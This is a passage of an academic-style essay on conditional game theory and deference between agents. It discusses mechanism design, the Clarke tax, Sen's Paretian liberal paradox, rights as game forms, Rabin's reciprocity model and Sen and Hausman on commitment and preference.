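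Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people have no reason to lie, offers B some protection but limits how B can respond to A's preferences. Suppose B goes south for one A that prefers south, but north for another whose preference for south is weaker. The second A would copy the first one's report. To remove every reason to lie, B must make the same choice for every A that prefers south, however strong the preference. With more destinations, B can let A pick from a limited list, such as north and west but not south. If A and B both report rankings, a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s applies. Any rule that accepts all possible rankings, picks a single outcome and can produce at least three different outcomes either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a false report.

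Payments allow the strength of preferences to count again. Stirling and Moon mention that Ephrati and Rosenschein used the *Clarke tax* for this purpose in systems of software agents. Each agent reports how much each option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent whose report changes the result pays for the loss it causes the others.

Suppose that 0.01 of utility is worth €1. If A's inclination toward north is 0.4, south is worth €20 more to A than north. South is worth €40 less than north to B, whose inclinations are 0.7 for north and 0.3 for south. With honest reports, north wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If A claims 0.1 instead, south wins by 1.2 to 0.8, but A must pay a tax equal to B's €40 loss for something worth €20. If A's true figure were 0.1, A would gladly pay the tax, because south would be worth €80 more to A than north. With a deference weight of 0.5, B already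 chooses the option with the highest total, so the tax makes honesty A's best choice without changing B's decisions. With a weight of 0.8, A would have to pay only a quarter of B's loss.

That loss must be calculated from B's inclinations. After A's false claim, B's ex post utilities are 0.40 for north and 0.60 for south. Measured by those utilities, B loses nothing by going south, so A would pay nothing and the lie would succeed. The money must also go to someone other than B, or B could profit by overstating its preference for north. The scheme again needs a common scale for comparing utilities between persons, in this case money.

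If A and B face many similar decisions, they can ration claims of strong preference instead of charging for them. A may call its preference strong only as often as strong preferences normally occur, so a false claim today uses up a claim that A may need later. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that this works well over a long series of decisions.

How much protection a designer needs depends on who owns the agents. Stirling and Moon quote Tuomas Sandholm, who argued in 1999 that protocols for independent businesses should assume that every agent pursues its own good. They reply that exclusive self-interest is a doubtful assumption for systems that need coordinated behaviour. This is a good reply when one engineer builds all the agents and can program them to report honestly. If rival companies own the agents, Sandholm's assumption is safer.

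The definition of a conditional preference covers how B responds to A's wish, but not how B learns what A wants. If A misreports its wishes, the problem is therefore in how the definition is used, not in the definition itself. Adding more conditions doesn't solve this if B still has to rely on A's word. The same weakness lets a briber in an influenced CP-net sway a whole group by paying its leader.

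### Two people with the same favourite

Even an honest report of A's favourite leaves out how A ranks the other outcomes. Two managers might both most want an autumn release with advertising. One cares mainly about advertising, and her second choice is a spring release with advertising. The other cares mainly about the date, and his second choice is an autumn release with testing. The employee in the earlier example has only one row for both managers. If advertising before an autumn release turns out to be impossible, under that row the employee falls back on autumn and testing, which suits the second manager but not the first.

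The theory does use the manager's other utilities to calculate ex post utilities, but it can use them badly. Suppose the first manager assigns a utility of 0.4 to a spring release with advertising. The calculation then gives a weight of 0.4 to the employee's row for a manager who *most* wants that outcome, and the employee's first choice in that row is spring and testing. The manager's liking for advertising therefore pushes the employee towards a tested spring release, the manager's least favourite outcome.

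A designer can avoid this by giving the employee a row for each complete ranking, as Dziewulski and Woźny do for their parent and descendant, but the table soon becomes unmanageable. For the buyers choosing among eight cars, the number of rows would increase from 8 to 545,835. Conditioning on the other agent's first and second choices is an improvement that needs fewer rows. Without ties, it takes 12 rows for four outcomes and 56 for eight.

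A's reasons can also matter. One colleague might want to meet on Thursday because of childcare and another because the office is quieter then. Someone might reasonably defer to the first but not the second. Stirling and Felin's definition of a conjecture leaves out such reasons.

The definitions also miss cases where A's preference rests on a mistake. Suppose A wants to go south only because A expects sunshine there, and B has seen a forecast of heavy rain. Following the table, B would go south, although A would want to go north if A knew about the rain. The obvious response is for B to tell A. If B cannot reach A, B could use separate rows for A's mistaken wish and A's informed one. But A's utilities do not provide weights for these rows, because A does not rank its own mistakes, so B would have to weight them by the probability that A is mistaken.

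With a deference weight of 0.5, B's utility for north is 0.35 if A's wish for the south is well informed, and 0.85 if A would really prefer the north. If p is the probability that A is mistaken, B's average utility for north is 0.35 + 0.5p, which is above one half when p exceeds 0.3. B would therefore override a clear request even if it thought the request was probably sound, because its own preference for north makes it quicker to act on a suspicion that A is wrong.

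The published definitions focus on a single favourite, but adding rows to the table can remove this limit. Including second choices only makes the table longer. To account for A's reasons and mistakes, B also needs beliefs about A's mind, and those beliefs give B new grounds for ignoring what A has asked for.

### Decisions that belong to someone else

Whether B may override a mistaken wish depends partly on whose decision it is. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of an operation without knowing what the patient most wants. The patient might want the operation but refuse it for religious reasons. Suppose A and B take turns choosing their destination, and this year is A's turn. A would enjoy the south more but chooses the north because a relative there is ill. B would go south if it followed A's tastes, but to respect A's right to decide it must go north, which it could do without knowing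 A's tastes.

Stirling and Moon criticised ordinary game theory for letting agents' preferences depend on what others choose, but not on what others prefer. But when agent B defers to agent A's authority, B's preferences should depend on what A chooses.

Economists have long argued about whether rights protect preferences or choices. The argument began with Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which defined rights in terms of preferences. As Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, the right applies to two outcomes that differ only in one person's private affairs. If that person prefers the first outcome, society must not choose the second when the first is available. Sen proved that giving even two people such a right can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one outcome to another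 if everybody does.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude could read it, Lewd could read it, or it could go unread.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude dislikes the book but would rather read it than have Lewd read it, and Lewd thinks reading it would do Prude good. Suppose an agent C wants to defer to each of them about their own reading, and to both where they agree.

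1. Lewd's right requires C to rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude's right requires "nobody reads it" to rank above "Prude reads it".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so C must too.

These requirements form a cycle, so no set of utilities can satisfy them. C's table would have to contain an impossible row. Splitting that row into more specific cases would not help, because the conflict exists even when C knows both rankings completely.

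If C knew only their favourites, it could not even identify Lewd's right. That right covers only the comparison between Lewd reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd's favourite is for Prude to read it, and C cannot infer from this which of the other two outcomes he prefers.

Gibbard proposed a solution in 1974. The economist Edi Karni describes it in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* as a system of *alienable* rights, meaning rights that their holders can give up. In this system, people waive a right if using it would lead to something they like no better than what they were trying to avoid. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which Prude likes least. Prude therefore waives his right, the second requirement no longer applies, and Prude reads the book.

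In Sen's own solution, from 1976, people who respect each other's rights claim only the part of their preferences that is compatible with those rights. If Lewd stops pressing his views about what Prude should read, the third requirement disappears and Lewd reads the book. C can follow either solution, but they lead to opposite results, and the idea of deference doesn't determine which is better. Gibbard's solution also has a drawback for anyone who wants to respect Prude's authority, because C works out the waiver from the two rankings, so Prude can lose his right without having agreed to give it up.

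Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that a right is instead a freedom to decide certain matters for oneself. Later economists developed this idea using *game forms*, which specify the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions. In an example from Gibbard, two people each choose a white or a blue shirt, and one wants to match while the other wants to differ. Whatever they wear, one of them would prefer to have changed shirts, so every outcome violates somebody's right in Sen's sense. If the right is simply to choose one's own shirt, nobody's right is violated. Gotoh and colleagues acknowledge that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under this definition. If Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, both have used their freedom, but both would still prefer Prude to have read it.

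Conditional preferences can represent deference to choices if their rows describe what A decides instead of what A wants. Another way to represent it is to include the procedure in the outcome. Gotoh and colleagues let people rank pairs of an outcome and the mechanism that produces it. They also distinguish between Ann marrying Edwin after two men proposed to her and Ann marrying him after only he proposed. In such a framework, B could rank "north, because A decided it" above "south, because B guessed that A would enjoy it".

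The restriction to wishes is therefore part of the definition and fairly easy to remove. Determining who has authority over what is harder. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place where no convention exists. One can claim a right to smoke and the other a right to clean air, and each could say that deference means respecting their own decision. Sen made the same objection to game forms in 1992, arguing that everything depends on how society decides which actions to allow each person. A designer who wants agents to respect authority has to assign it first. Two agents who each believe the decision belongs to the other are no better off than two agents with full mutual deference, who may never settle on anything.

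### Returning kindness

People often give way to someone who has given way to them. Whether they do can depend on what the other person could have done instead, which we cannot tell from that person's favourite outcome.

The economist Matthew Rabin built a model of such behaviour in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). A player's utility in the model is

m · (own payoff) + (the other's kindness) · (1 + own kindness),

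where m sets how much the material payoff matters. Kindness compares what a player gives the other with what the player could have given. In the robbers' game, a robber who expects the partner to refuse can give the partner a payoff of 3 by refusing or 0 by confessing. The midpoint is 1.5. Refusing gives 1.5 more than that, and dividing by the range of 3 makes the kindness 0.5. Confessing has a kindness of −0.5.

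Suppose each robber expects the other to refuse and so regards the other as kind. Refusing is then worth 3m + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3m + 0.75, and confessing is worth 4m + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4m + 0.25. Refusing is better if m is below one half. If each expects the other to confess, each regards the other as unkind and both confess.

Now suppose the partner has no opportunity to confess. The partner still refuses, and may still want both of them to refuse, but gets no credit for kindness because there was no alternative. Refusing is then worth 3m and confessing 4m, so confessing is better however small m is. A conditional preference that depends only on what the partner most wants would have the same row in both cases.

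*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, 2003) reports this pattern in an experiment with ultimatum games. In each game, the proposer could offer to keep 8 units and give the responder 2, or make one other offer, which varied between games.

| The proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8, 2 |
|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 44% |
| 2, 8 | 27% |
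| none | 18% |
| 10, 0 | 9% |

Responders were nearly five times as likely to reject a division that let the proposer keep 8 when the proposer could have offered an equal division as when the only alternative was to keep everything. Stirling and Felin's indignation index is the closest thing to reciprocity in conditional game theory, but a single index predicts the same response to every proposer who wants to keep 8, whatever the alternatives were. A modeller would need a different index for each set of alternatives to fit these results.

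Past actions are easier to include. On the trip, B could use a deference weight of 0.5 if A gave way last time and 0.2 if A did not. A's wish to go south changes B's choice only if the weight exceeds 2/7, so B repays a concession by going south and otherwise goes north. The designer needs one table for each relevant history.

Preferences that depend on other people's beliefs are more difficult to represent. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), by John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, studies games in which payoffs depend on what players believe as well as what they do. In one example, a person can send a friend flowers or chocolates. The friend likes both, but the sender enjoys surprising people and so prefers to send whichever gift the friend doesn't expect. The friend's wishes therefore don't help predict the gift. If a conjecture instead describes what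 the friend expects, as it can in Stirling and Tummolini's version, a table with two rows represents the sender's preferences exactly.

But a friend who knows about this table will revise the expectation. Expecting either gift makes the other likely, so the expectation can be correct only if it gives each an equal chance. Psychological game theory and Rabin's model both require players' beliefs to be correct in equilibrium. Adding rows to the table cannot ensure this, because a row describes the response to a belief and does not determine whether the belief is true. Conditioning on alternatives and past actions can capture much of reciprocity, but modelling the part that depends on intentions also requires a theory of which beliefs the players will hold.

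### Acting against one's own preferences

All these extensions assume that an agent acts on its preferences once it has formed them. Sen (1977) questioned this in *Rational Fools*. He distinguished *sympathy*, which is feeling worse because of another person's troubles, from *commitment*, which is helping even though an available alternative would be better for the helper. A person who acts to stop torture may be acting from sympathy if the thought of it upsets them, but is acting from commitment if they act because torture is wrong and feel no worse for knowing about it.

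Sen illustrates the distinction with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second points out that this is the one he has got. The second boy's reply would be fair if the first had liked leaving the large apple to his friend, but his annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small one only out of good manners.

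*Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005) extends the argument. Gary Becker and others had broadened the idea of self-interest to include concern for others, but in Sen's view they still treated rational people as pursuing only their own interest. Sen argues that people can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals already include the good of others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he describes an airline passenger who agrees to lower a window blind so that a neighbour can play a computer game, even though the passenger would like the sun and thinks the game is silly.

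The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees about what to call this. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005) and, at more length, *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he argues that economists should use "preference" for a ranking that takes account of everything a person considers relevant to a choice, including duties, manners and promises. The passenger enjoys sunlight more but, all things considered, prefers to lower the blind. On this definition, commitment influences preferences and cannot conflict with them. Hausman does not deny that people make sacrifices or act on principle. The advantage of the broad definition is that preferences and beliefs together can explain choices, whereas with a narrower one, economists would also have to say when people act on their preferences.

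The rankings in B's table must be preferences as Hausman defines them. Conditional game theory uses ex post utilities to find equilibria, assuming that agents choose according to these utilities. If B's table recorded only what B enjoys, B might rank north first and still go south out of a sense of duty, and the theory would predict the wrong trip. Stirling and Felin cite Hausman in support of their project because he called for research into "how agents confronting a strategic interaction construct the game they play". A conditional preference describes one step in that construction.

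Proper deference also depends on which wishes B responds to. If the second boy's table depended on the first boy's all-things-considered preference, the second boy would take the large apple and believe he was being considerate. To defer properly, he would have to respond to what the first boy would like apart from his manners. In Hausman's terminology, a person can prefer something in one respect and not overall, but a designer has to record the narrower preference separately. The formula for the trip does this with a separate term for B's inclination. The general definition does not, because a row contains only one number for each outcome, and that number already combines taste with concern for others.

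A designer who keeps the two apart can also avoid treating ex post utility as a measure of welfare. If two robbers refuse to confess because each thinks it wrong to exploit the other, mutual refusal may have the highest ex post utility for both. This explains what they do, but it doesn't mean that either would be happier serving two years than going free.

Sen's claim about rules that go beyond one's goals does not require a change to the definition. A passenger's table can rank "blind down" first if the neighbour wants it down, whether or not the passenger has adopted the neighbour's goal. Adding outcomes to the table might reveal the difference, though adding conditions would not. Suppose the neighbour's battery is running out and the passenger has a spare charger. A passenger who has made the neighbour's enjoyment a goal has a reason to offer it, while one who only follows a rule against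 getting in other people's way can lower the blind and do nothing more.
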